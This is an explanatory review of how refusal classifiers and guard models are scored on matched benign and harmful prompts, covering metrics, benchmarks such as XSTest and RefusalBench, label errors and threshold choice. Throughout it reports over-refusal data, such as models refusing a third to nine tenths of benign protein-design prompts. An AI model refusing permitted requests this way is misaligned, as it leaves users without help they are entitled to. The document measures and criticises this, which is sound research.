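# Evaluating Refusal Classifiers on Contrastive Benign and Harmful Prompts

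## What a refusal classifier does and what a contrastive pair tests

A refusal classifier is the part of an AI system that determines whether to refuse a user's request. Companies that run chat assistants need one to stop requests for help with violence, fraud or malware while letting ordinary requests through. Researchers call the refusal of a benign request over-refusal. A stricter classifier usually stops more harmful requests but also more benign ones, so the error rate on one kind of request means little without the error rate on the other.

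A contrastive pair is the hardest test of both. It consists of a benign prompt and a harmful prompt that share a topic and similar wording but differ in what makes one of them harmful. Each prompt is called a contrastive exemplar. Developers can train a classifier on exemplars, test it on them, or keep them as reference points for judging new prompts.

### Three kinds of refusal classifier

A guard model is a separate language model that runs before or alongside the assistant. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's technical report on its own guard, says that a guard inspects a request before the assistant generates anything and helps decide whether to allow, block, log or escalate it. Guards typically answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", but the probabilities they assign to those words can be turned into a score. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own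 Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) computes a score for Meta's Llama Guard 3 by subtracting the log-probability of "safe" from that of "unsafe".

A probe is a small classifier that reads the assistant's activations, the internal numbers the assistant computes while processing the prompt, so it needs no second language model. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, built one by running 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests through the model, averaging the activations of each group, and subtracting one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations extend along that direction. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes began as a diagnostic technique for finding out what information a model's internal states hold. They became safety monitors largely because they need little extra computation,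 since the assistant has already done most of it.

Developers also train the assistant itself to refuse, and that yes-or-no decision has an underlying score too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities that an assistant assigns to a fixed list of refusal replies. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained a model to begin every refusal with a special marker, then measured the probability of that marker. The system refuses when this probability exceeds a threshold *T* that the user chooses, so raising *T* makes refusals rarer without retraining.

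A probe's output is not always separate from the assistant's own decision. Mishra and colleagues found that a probe reading the activations just before the reply mostly follows what the assistant is about to do, while one reading them at the end of the user's text is largely independent of it.

Other tools with a similar name read a finished response and label it a refusal or an answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists several ways to do this: searching for stock phrases, running a small trained model (which it calls a "refusal classifier") and asking a general-purpose language model. These response judges are used only to score experiments, but researchers usually infer an assistant's own decision from its reply, so a bad judge produces a wrong refusal rate.

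Phrase matching can count helpful answers as refusals and miss real refusals. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical answer that opens "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort" and then helps, which a phrase filter would count as a refusal. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked judges against human labels on 200 responses. Phrase matching was 77.5% accurate and missed 41 of 94 refusals, while GPT-4o was 94.0% accurate. (The two human annotators agreed on only 90.5% of responses, so some have no clear label.) The gap was smaller in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where phrase matching agreed with people on 90.0% of responses and the WildGuard model on 96.3%. Phrase matching can also make an assistant look much more compliant than it is. When Mishra and colleagues audited 135 replies to harmful prompts that phrase matching had counted as answers, only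 13 gave harmful help.

### One pair, from text to verdict

The prompts "How do I kill a process on this computer?" and "How do I kill a person in this building?" both use the word "kill", but only the second is harmful. Killing a computer process is a standard example of this difficulty, and *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) uses it to show how a guard that relies on harmful-sounding words makes mistakes.

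The classifier gives each text *x* a score *s*(*x*), where a higher score means the text is more likely to be harmful. Suppose it scores the request about the process 0.62 and the one about the person 0.91. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The system refuses when *s*(*x*) exceeds a threshold τ. If τ is 0.7, it answers the request about the process and refuses the one about the person. With the same scores, it would refuse both if τ were 0.5 and answer both if τ were 0.95.

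One way to choose τ is to collect a calibration set, a sample of benign prompts whose scores fix the threshold. If a company wants at least 95% of benign prompts to pass, it can score 1,000 of them and set τ at the value that only 50 exceed. This required minimum is a benign-pass constraint, and it may apply to the average over all prompts or separately within every topic. Schwarz instead set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores of 100 harmful prompts, so that about 95% of such prompts would score above it. A global threshold is a single τ used for every topic and every group of users.

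A test on 100 pairs might then come out as follows.

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Benign prompts | 30 (false positives) | 70 (true negatives) | 100 |

The catch rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of harmful prompts that the system refuses, which here is 90/100, or 0.90. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it refuses, which is 30/100, or 0.30. The benign pass rate is one minus the false-positive rate, or 0.70.

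The pair-correct rate is the share of pairs in which the system passes the benign prompt and refuses the harmful one. The table doesn't show how many pairs contain both errors, so it doesn't determine this rate. Of the 100 pairs, the system passes the harmful prompt in 10 and refuses the benign prompt in 30. If those are all different pairs, 40 fail and the rate is 0.60; if the 10 are among the 30, the rate is 0.70. The pair-correct rate can therefore never exceed the lower of the benign pass rate and the harmful refusal rate, and it may be lower than both.

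Two more measures don't depend on the threshold, and a second pair shows how they differ. Suppose "How do I report cash income to the tax office?" scores 0.15 and "How do I hide cash income from the tax office?" scores 0.44. Within-pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher, which here is two out of two. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random harmful prompt from the test set scores above a random benign one, regardless of pair. Three of the four possible comparisons come out right, but the harmful prompt about hiding income (0.44) scores below the benign prompt about killing a process (0.62), so AUROC is 0.75.

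The classifier separated both pairs by the same margin, 0.29. But each prompt about killing scored 0.47 higher than its counterpart about tax, and this difference, the topic offset, lowered the AUROC. At τ = 0.7, the offset also causes the classifier to miss the harmful tax prompt, which gets answered, so the pair-correct rate is one half.

All of these figures assume that the labels are correct, which is sometimes doubtful. *GLiGuard* (2026) reviewed its guard's false positives and found real mistakes over figurative phrases such as "burn it down", but also a notable portion where the benchmark's "safe" label was itself debatable.

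### Why random benign prompts are a weak test

The topic offset helps a classifier on an ordinary test set. Such a set typically takes its harmful prompts from a collection like AdvBench and its benign ones from general instructions like Alpaca. Hardly any of the benign prompts concern weapons or killing, so a classifier that only recognises alarming topics will label nearly every prompt correctly.

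Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *False Sense of Security*. Their probes were over 98% accurate on data of this sort. Naive Bayes, a decades-old method that counts words and short phrases, did nearly as well, with most scores above 95%. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar, turning a request about making a bomb into one about making bread. Accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%, so the probes flagged most of the harmless rewrites. Paraphrasing those rewrites brought accuracy back to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful collections as well as their vocabulary. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the benign prompts with alarming words from the test set XSTest.

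Other kinds of classifier share this weakness with probes. On held-out prompts of the familiar kind, Mishra and colleagues measured an AUROC of at least 0.998 for probes, 1.000 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.96 to 0.98 for a classifier that sees only weighted word counts. They then assembled 2,248 prompts whose wording suggests the wrong class, such as harmful requests inside a respectable argument and harmless ones with a violent word added. On these prompts, the AUROC of Latent Guard, a published probe, fell to a median of 0.62 across fifteen assistants, and that of Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.81. The assistants refused about one in three of the harmful prompts and one in twenty of the benign ones. For a fair comparison, the researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged as many benign prompts as the assistant had refused. Llama Guard 3 then caught 40% of the harmful prompts and Latent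 Guard caught 23%.

Probes appear to detect more than surface wording. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes trained on XSTest, where alarming words occur in both classes, reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on that set, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On prompts from a different benchmark, the lead was smaller (0.67 to 0.84 against 0.64). Wang and colleagues had trained on data where the wording alone was enough to tell the classes apart, and a classifier is unlikely to learn more than it needs to separate its training examples.

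### Small edits that change the correct label

The remedy for such tests predates chat assistants. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) studied classifiers that decide whether a film review is favourable. In their data, "horror" appeared more often in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising the genre. They paid crowd workers to revise each review to reverse its verdict, keeping it coherent and making only the necessary changes. For example, "thoroughly captivating" might become "thoroughly mind numbing", with the rest of the sentence unchanged.

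A linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews classified 80% of the originals correctly but only 51% of the revised ones, about the same as guessing. Doubling the number of original reviews in training raised accuracy on the revised reviews only to 54%. Training on originals and revisions together raised it to 87%, with 84% on the originals. BERT, a language model with far more general training, lost much less accuracy even without training on revisions, falling from 87% on the originals to 82% on the revised reviews.

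Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, turned the idea into a testing method. They edited test items from ten existing language datasets by hand, making small changes that typically change the correct answer. An item and its edits form a contrast set. The editors were researchers who knew the dataset well, and they worked without consulting a model so that the edits would not target one model's quirks. Model scores fell on all ten datasets, by 5 to 26 points. People did about as well on the edited film reviews as on the originals. On one reading-comprehension dataset, however, people lost 7 points and the model lost 15, so part of the model's drop may come from harder questions.

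Their stricter measure, contrast consistency, is the share of sets in which the model is right on every member. For sets of two, this equals the pair-correct rate. The clearest example comes from grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". A parser got 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones right, but it got both members of a set right only 17.3% of the time. If its successes on the two had been independent, that figure would have been about 30%. The parser tended to read both sentences the same way, which gets one of them right and the pair wrong. A classifier that refuses every prompt containing "kill" fails the same way.

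Gardner and colleagues state explicitly that a contrast set can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong but not that it is right, because nobody can write out every nearby case. A set of pairs also covers only the distinctions its writers thought of. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that workers who rely on simple patterns alter only a few of the features that determine the label.

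Safety researchers have adopted the method but allow larger edits. *HaloGuard 1.0* names both of these works as its starting point, but its benign prompts are plausible requests from education, journalism or defensive security rather than minimal rewordings. A pair that differs by only a few words can still be easy to tell apart. The two "kill" prompts are worded almost identically, yet one is about operating systems and the other about murder. Schwarz offers a closer match, in which one request is to analyse a malicious program during an authorised incident response and the other is to adapt the same program for unauthorised deployment. The two requests share nearly all their technical vocabulary.

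That example also shows a limit on what any such pair can test. Schwarz writes the correct label as *H* = *h*(*T*, *I*, *C*), a function of the text, the person's intent and the context, including whether they have authorisation. The classifier receives only *T*, so no threshold can separate two people who type identical words for opposite purposes. Schwarz therefore labelled each request by the action it expressed and left actual intent and authorisation out of the test.

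## How classifiers score on matched benign and harmful prompts

A contrastive test gets harder as its benign and harmful prompts become more alike, and public test sets vary widely in how similar the two are. Some test sets also don't record which prompts are paired, so researchers using them can report a catch rate and a benign pass rate but not a pair-correct rate.

### How closely the prompts match

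Developers of guard models still report scores on XSTest, for which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 clearly safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Each prompt is a single English question that shares vocabulary with unsafe requests. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") or a figure of speech, such as killing time. Others keep the violent meaning but apply it to a harmless target, as in gutting a fish, or set it in a video game. The rest ask for definitions of alarming terms, facts about grim historical events, reasons for nonsensical discrimination (why white grapes should not have kids), or private details of public bodies and fictional characters.

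The researchers then made minimal edits to turn these prompts into 200 unsafe ones, for example by changing a question about killing a Python process into one about killing a person. In six of the ten types, each safe prompt has its own unsafe counterpart, which gives 150 pairs. In the four types on discrimination and privacy, each unsafe prompt is paired with two safe ones, so 100 safe prompts share 50 unsafe ones. Researchers can therefore score XSTest by pair if they decide how to count the shared prompts. In practice they report separate rates for safe and unsafe prompts, as do all the XSTest results below.

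OR-Bench works in the opposite direction, rewriting harmful prompts to be benign. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) describe it as the XSTest approach scaled up to 80,000 prompts in ten categories. They also cite its main result, a positive correlation across 32 models between safety alignment and over-refusal. Each rewritten prompt has a harmful original, so pairs exist in principle, but OR-Bench results are usually reported as one refusal rate for benign prompts and another for harmful ones. Checking 80,000 labels by hand is also hardly practical, though Röttger and colleagues could do so with 450.

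Weidener and colleagues built RefusalBench, which covers only computational protein design. It has 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group set the same task for different target proteins. In the benign version, the target is a human protein with no biosecurity flag. In the borderline version, it comes from an organism that requires a Biosafety Level 3 laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen. In the dual-use version, it is a toxin or comes from an organism in the highest biosafety class or on the US government's list of select agents. Because these rules are fixed, anyone can reproduce the labels. The researchers also checked that prompt length did not differ significantly between the three risk levels and that no technical keyword appeared at only one level.

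The prompts are less closely matched than this description suggests. In the example group that Weidener and colleagues print, the benign and dual-use prompts differ in their target, the modelling software they name, the binding strength they ask for and their phrasing. The last three differences are unlikely to make a request look dangerous.

A dual-use prompt is also not necessarily harmful. A protein that binds tightly to a toxin could be the first step towards an antidote. A researcher can score the groups in RefusalBench pair by pair, counting a success when the model answers the benign version and refuses the dual-use one, but people could reasonably disagree about whether the model should refuse the dual-use version. RefusalBench has 15 control prompts that a model plainly ought to refuse. Comparing the benign prompts with these controls avoids the disagreement, but the controls belong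 to no group, so the prompts being compared are no longer matched.

Some biology benchmarks don't match benign prompts with harmful ones. BioTIER, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 144 benign scientific questions, 249 prompts about catastrophic harm and 149 about legitimate but exploitable research. It gives one rate for each set.

### Why one error rate misleads

The original XSTest results come from very outdated models, but they clearly show the problem with reading the results for only half of the test. Röttger and colleagues read every reply themselves and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which a model refuses and then helps anyway. The table gives only full refusals.

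| Model (2023) | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% |

Mistral 7B without a system prompt had the lowest over-refusal rate, but it also fully complied with 64% of the unsafe prompts. Adding a system prompt that stressed safety made it refuse more of both the safe and unsafe prompts, and Llama 2's original system prompt had the same effect on that model. Both system prompts had roughly the same effect as lowering the threshold for refusal.

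*IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) reports that its guard model for Indian languages has a 0.00% over-refusal rate on XSTest, and concludes that the model improves safety without suppressing legitimate use. This rate supports the conclusion only if the same model, at the same setting, also catches most of XSTest's unsafe prompts, because a model that let every prompt through would score 0.00% too.

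Averages over a whole test set can also hide which kinds of prompts cause the errors. Llama 2 with its original system prompt refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context such as a video game, but only 3 of the 25 about public figures and institutions. GPT-4 had an overall benign pass rate of about 94%, but 13 of the 16 safe prompts it refused asked for private details of fictional characters.

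Röttger and colleagues attribute these failures to lexical overfitting, meaning the models react to particular words rather than to the whole sentence. Words such as "killing" may have appeared mostly in unsafe examples during Llama 2's safety training. The researchers could not check this because Meta had not published the training data. But the explanation fits the pattern of errors, since Llama 2 often identified a question as being about a game and refused anyway.

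### Guard models on XSTest

Recent guards do much better on both benign and harmful prompts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* introduces Arbiter, an eight-billion-parameter guard that briefly states the strongest plausible harmless and harmful readings of a prompt, compares them, and then gives a verdict. It takes about two thirds of a second per prompt, ten times as long as a comparable guard that answers immediately.

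In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, the same team (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) then trained a faster version called LR-Guard. It replaces the written arguments with 32 learned tokens that the model processes in one pass. LR-Guard runs about 19 times faster than Arbiter when handling one prompt at a time.

Both works compare their guard with five results from an earlier paper, for which they give only precision and recall. Recall is the catch rate, and precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. Together with the numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, these determine the false-positive rate. Llama Guard 3, for example, has a recall of 80%, so it caught 160 of the 200 unsafe prompts. Its precision of 95.2% means that it flagged 168 prompts in all, including 8 of the 250 safe ones, which is a false-positive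 rate of 3.2%. The calculation assumes that the earlier paper used the complete test set, which seems right because all five results correspond to whole numbers of prompts at that size.

| Guard | Unsafe prompts caught | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | 97.0% | 4.8% |
| RLShield (Llama 2) | 96.5% | 11.6% (calculated) |
| LR-Guard | 95.5% | 4.0% |
| GradSafe | 93.5% | 9.6% (calculated) |
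| RLShield (Llama 3.1) | 91.0% | 3.6% (calculated) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.0% | 3.2% (calculated) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 77.5% | 6.8% (calculated) |

Arbiter caught far more unsafe prompts than Llama Guard 3, missing 6 compared with Llama Guard 3's 40. It also flagged slightly more safe prompts (12 against 8).

Arbiter and LR-Guard performed too similarly to rank with confidence. LR-Guard flagged two fewer safe prompts but missed three more unsafe ones. With 250 safe prompts, a measured false-positive rate of 4.8% is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 8% on similar questions.

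These rates also don't show which guard handles pairs better. Suppose a scorer pairs each of the 250 safe prompts with its unsafe contrast. Arbiter's 12 false positives cause 12 pairs to fail. Its 6 misses cause between 6 and 12 to fail, depending on how many of the missed prompts are paired with two safe ones. If the errors overlap as much as possible, 12 pairs fail in total and the pair-correct rate is 95.2%. If they don't overlap and every missed prompt belongs to two pairs, 24 pairs fail and the rate is 90.4%. The same reasoning gives a range of 88.8% to 96.0% for LR-Guard. Arbiter's range falls within LR-Guard's, so only the prompt-by-prompt results could show which guard handles pairs better.

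XSTest also seems to be a fairly easy contrastive test by now. Llama Guard 3 caught 80% of its unsafe prompts while flagging about 3% of the safe ones. On Mishra and colleagues' prompts with misleading wording, it caught only 40% of the harmful prompts while flagging about 5% of the benign ones. XSTest's prompts are short single questions, and the harmful requests are not disguised.

A classifier with a low false-positive rate on XSTest can still have a high one on another test set. The version of Arbiter in the table was trained on WildGuardMix. It flagged 6.2% of the benign prompts in WildGuardMix's test set, 5.2% of those in ToxicChat, and 38.5% of those in AEGIS2.0, a safety dataset from Nvidia researchers. LR-Guard's rates were nearly the same, including 40.1% on AEGIS2.0.

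Differences in what the datasets label unsafe could explain much of this jump. When the researchers trained Arbiter on AEGIS2.0 instead, its false-positive rate there fell to 13.5%, although its miss rate rose from 7.8% to 14.0%. A guard evidently learns its training dataset's policy, among other things, and is then scored as wrong where another dataset's policy differs.

### Guards and general-purpose models on the same prompts

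Developers choose their own baselines and often copy the baselines' scores, as above, so an independent comparison on identical prompts is more informative. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Hu took about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, half harmful and half benign, and reframed each item as a decision about whether to flag it. Hu tested six general-purpose models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and four guards. Hu excluded one benchmark, on everyday moral judgements, from the comparison with guards because it falls outside what they are meant to detect. The table shows averages over the remaining six.

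| System | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (mean of six) | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |

All four guards flag fewer benign items than the general-purpose models do on average, but Llama Guard 3 misses a third of the harmful items and ShieldGemma misses half. ShieldGemma's written policy covers only four kinds of harm, so some of its misses are requests it was never meant to catch. WildGuard and Aegis do better than the general-purpose average on both benign and harmful items, though each was trained on data that overlapped with one of the six benchmarks.

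Which guard is best depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Hu writes the average loss per item as *R* = (1 − π)·*FA* + π·λ·*Miss*, where π is the share of items that are harmful, *FA* is the false-positive rate, *Miss* is the share of harmful items missed, and λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. Compared with Llama Guard 3, WildGuard flags 8.3 percentage points more of the benign items and misses 23.6 points fewer of the harmful ones. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the two break even when 0.083(1 − π) = 0.236π, or π ≈ 0.26, so WildGuard is better only if more than about a quarter of requests are harmful. If a miss is ten times as bad, the break-even point drops to about 3.4%.

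Hu gives separate XSTest figures only for the general-purpose models. Five of the six missed none of the harmful prompts but flagged between 21% and 97% of the safe ones. The sixth, OLMo-2-7B, flagged 9% of the safe prompts and missed 16% of the harmful ones. The 97% figure is for Llama-3.1-8B, the model from which the Arbiter team trained its guard. The gap between that and the guard's 4.8% is far too large for the two tests' different instructions and slightly different prompts to explain all of it, so safety training on labelled prompts evidently helps a great deal.

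Llama-3.1-8B's 97% false-positive rate on XSTest doesn't reliably show how well it can tell safe prompts from harmful ones. Hu asked the models to answer (A) for "flag" or (B) for "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's rate fell to 33%, and it missed only 3% of the harmful prompts. Rewording the instruction instead of swapping the letters lowered the rate to 49%. Gemma-2-9B's false-positive rate fell from 34% to 14% after the swap, and it still missed no harmful prompts. A preference for one letter shifts every answer in the same direction, as a badly placed threshold would. For Gemma at least, the harmful prompts must have scored well above many of the safe prompts it had flagged.

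The models' confidence gives only limited warning of such errors. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, the six general-purpose models were 94% confident and 74% accurate. Hu also tested the effect of having people review the half of the items on which each model was least confident. The average error rate on the other half was still 15%, compared with 26% across all items.

Safety-Flag doesn't report pair-level results, and its sampling probably broke up most of the XSTest pairs. If Hu drew the 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts independently, the sample would include both prompts for only about 50 of the 250 possible pairings. The prompt-by-prompt decisions are public, so anyone could score those pairs.

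### Models that refuse the same dangerous requests

RefusalBench tests assistants rather than guards. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues gave each of 19 models the 141 prompts five times. The system prompt told the model only to be a helpful computational biology assistant. Three language models, made by Nvidia, Cohere and AI21, labeled the replies. Each reply got the majority label, or the most restrictive one if all three judges disagreed. One of the tested models was also made by Nvidia, and two judges from other companies labeled its replies.

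The online leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, adds three later models and highlights the nine models that refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous control prompts. Although these nine have similar refusal rates on the dangerous prompts, their rates on benign prompts differ widely.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Control refusals minus benign refusals | Dual-use refusals minus benign refusals |
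|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57% | 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 95% | 0.09 | 0.04 |

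The last two columns are versions of Youden's *J*, the catch rate minus the false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that refuses benign and harmful prompts equally often. The leaderboard gives the version based on the control prompts. The last column can be calculated from the two refusal rates in the table. It appears to be the version in Weidener and colleagues' abstract, where Grok 4.20's *J* is 0.787, compared with 0.97 on the leaderboard.

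On matched prompts, *J* is also the lowest possible pair-correct rate. Suppose a model refuses a share *c* of the riskier prompts and a share *f* of the benign ones. The pair-correct rate is lowest when every refusal of a benign prompt falls in a group where the model also refuses the riskier version. The share of groups that succeed is then *c* − *f*, which is *J*. The last column is therefore each model's lowest possible pair-correct rate if refusing the dual-use version counts as correct. For the five Claude models, it is also the actual rate, apart from rounding, because they refused all the dual-use prompts.

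Gemini 3.1 Pro's score depends heavily on the choice of harmful prompts. Against the control prompts, it separates benign from harmful almost perfectly (*J* = 0.92). Against the matched dual-use prompts, its *J* falls to 0.13 because it answers most of them. Whether this is a serious weakness or good judgement depends on whether a request to design a protein that binds a toxin deserves a refusal, which the benchmark does not establish.

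The gap between 3% and 91% is too wide to be due to sampling chance, but smaller differences should be interpreted cautiously. Each benign rate is based on 47 prompts, and asking each one five times provides less information than asking five different prompts. There are only 15 dangerous control prompts, so a model that refused all of them could still, at 95% confidence, answer up to about 18% of similar requests. Claude Opus 4.8 is also harder to compare with the other models because the researchers had to replace two of the three judges before testing it.

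It isn't always clear which component is refusing. Weidener and colleagues suspect that the refusals from Anthropic's models come from the company's API (the interface through which developers reach the models) rather than from the models themselves. 99.8% of those refusals had the same reason code, "safety policy", but this is weak evidence because the code would fit almost any refusal of a biology request. Better evidence comes from a smaller test with four differently worded system prompts, where refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the three others. A filter that ignores the system prompt would produce this result, but so would a model whose trained refusal behavior is hard to change by prompting.

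A refusal rate also leaves out replies that fall between a refusal and a plain answer. Nine of the 18 frontier models in the study often hedged on dual-use prompts before helping, which a yes-or-no measure counts as a plain answer. Röttger and colleagues saw the same thing in 2023, when Llama 2 partly refused more than a fifth of the safe prompts and refused another 38% outright.

Over-refusal appears much rarer on unmatched biology prompts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives BioTIER scores for a model called Beam and several competitors. Beam responded as expected to 97.2% of the benign questions, and the others to between 97.7% and 100%. On RefusalBench, by contrast, seven of the nine strictest models refused about a third or more of the benign prompts. The two tests cover different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of benign prompts probably explains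 much of the gap. BioTIER's harmful prompts were harder than its benign ones. Beam refused only 62.9% of the prompts about catastrophic harm and 67.3% of those about exploitable research, yet ranked second in both categories.

### How far the labels can be trusted

The rates above all depend on the benchmarks' labels being correct. Hu checked the labels by asking two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks without seeing the originals. Both models agreed with every XSTest label, as one would hope for a test set designed to be obvious to people.

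Agreement was lowest on Aegis, the predecessor of AEGIS2.0. Hu measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two judge models scored 0.68 and 0.61 against the Aegis labels, each disagreeing with about four or five of the 25, but they scored 0.91 against each other. Either several labels are wrong or the two models apply a similar standard of safety that differs from the one used to label Aegis. A sample of 25 is too small to show which, but the disagreement suggests that Arbiter's poor result on AEGIS2.0 (38.5%) may not be due only to the guard's errors.

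Astroware AI reviewed the errors of its guard, HaloGuard, and attributed many of them to wrong benchmark labels, as GLiGuard's developers did with some of their false positives. Such claims are more plausible for an accurate guard, because wrong labels account for a larger share of its apparent errors. In a hypothetical benchmark where 4% of labels are wrong, a guard that is wrong on 2% of prompts would disagree with the label on about 5.8% of prompts, assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated. The label would be at fault in about two thirds of those cases. If the guard were wrong on 10% of prompts, the label would be at fault in only about a quarter of the disagreements.

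But a developer who relabels its own guard's errors has an interest in the result, and even an honest review of this kind is biased. Because it looks only at prompts where the guard and the label disagree, it can turn errors into successes but never the reverse. Prompts where both are wrong still count as correct. A fairer check would give outside reviewers a mix of the guard's apparent errors and successes, without telling them which is which, and would also score competing guards against the corrected labels.

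Labeling errors distort pair-level scores more than prompt-level scores, because one wrong label makes the whole pair unreliable. If 4% of labels are wrong, independently of each other, a perfect classifier will appear to get 96% of prompts right but only about 92% of pairs. Arbiter and LR-Guard already score close to that on XSTest. On a less carefully labeled test set, it would be hard to tell whether further progress was real.

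Errors in judging the replies also affect assistants' scores, and on XSTest these errors could be large. Röttger and colleagues labelled replies by hand and found that Mistral 7B with a safety prompt fully refused 87.5% of the unsafe prompts and partly refused another 9%. Phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 67%, and GPT-4 as a judge gave a full-refusal rate of 67.5%. Both methods still ranked the five systems in the right order, so they are more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how often one refuses. RefusalBench uses automatic judges and sends a case to a person only when agreement among the judges is very low.

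The text of some prompts doesn't settle whether a classifier should refuse them, and more careful labelling won't fix this. XSTest labels a question about staging a massacre for a television show as safe, but Röttger and colleagues accept that a company might sensibly refuse such questions, because otherwise anyone could obtain dangerous instructions by calling them fiction. They similarly accept that GPT-4 may have to refuse to give private details of fictional characters in order to be strict about real people. A classifier that refuses these prompts loses points on XSTest even though the refusals may be deliberate policy. RefusalBench avoids such disputes by labelling each prompt according to the official status of the target organism or toxin. Its labels are consistent, but they still don't reflect who is asking or why.

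## Why one threshold fails when benign prompts must pass

A refusal classifier can rank nearly every contrastive pair correctly and still miss most of the harmful prompts in a topic when a company uses one threshold for all topics and requires a minimum share of benign prompts to pass in each. A model with two topics shows why.

### Setting the threshold from benign scores

Let α be the share of benign prompts that a company is willing to refuse. The quantile rule sets the threshold τ at the (1 − α) quantile of the benign scores, as in the earlier example where 50 of 1,000 benign prompts scored above τ (α = 0.05). The rule doesn't use the scores of harmful prompts, so it doesn't guarantee any particular catch rate.

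With a finite calibration set, the standard version of the rule is slightly more cautious. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) applies it to a system that labels intrusion alerts. The rule picks the lowest value *q* for which the number of calibration scores at or below *q*, divided by *n* + 1 instead of *n*, is at least 1 − α. With 1,000 benign prompts and α = 0.05, that is the 951st lowest score, which 49 prompts exceed. A new benign prompt from the same mix as the calibration set then has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the distribution of scores.

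Developers of guard models often skip this step and use a fixed cutoff of 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tried other cutoffs on ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 and found that their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was highest at a cutoff of around 0.1. In Hu's comparison, the two guards missed half and a third of the harmful items, respectively, which may be partly because the cutoff was too high.

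A benign-pass constraint, like any single error rate, means little on its own. Li proves the equivalent for security alerts, where a system that never decides automatically meets any limit on wrong automatic decisions. A high catch rate alone is no better. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic prototype, tuned mainly to resist attacks, that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Developers therefore look for the best detection that the constraint allows. For example, the prompt guard in *Gate AI* (2026) uses the threshold with the highest F1 among those that flag at most 1% of benign prompts. The limit is 1% because operators report that users start to ignore or bypass a detector that exceeds it.

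A limit on the average false-positive rate can still allow a high rate in individual topics. Suppose a topic makes up a share *w* of benign prompts and the system refuses a share *f* of those prompts. The average false-positive rate is the sum of *w* × *f* over all topics. No single term can exceed the total, so an average limit of α guarantees only that *f* ≤ α/*w*. If α is 5% and a topic makes up 5% of benign prompts, the system could refuse every benign prompt in that topic and still meet the limit.

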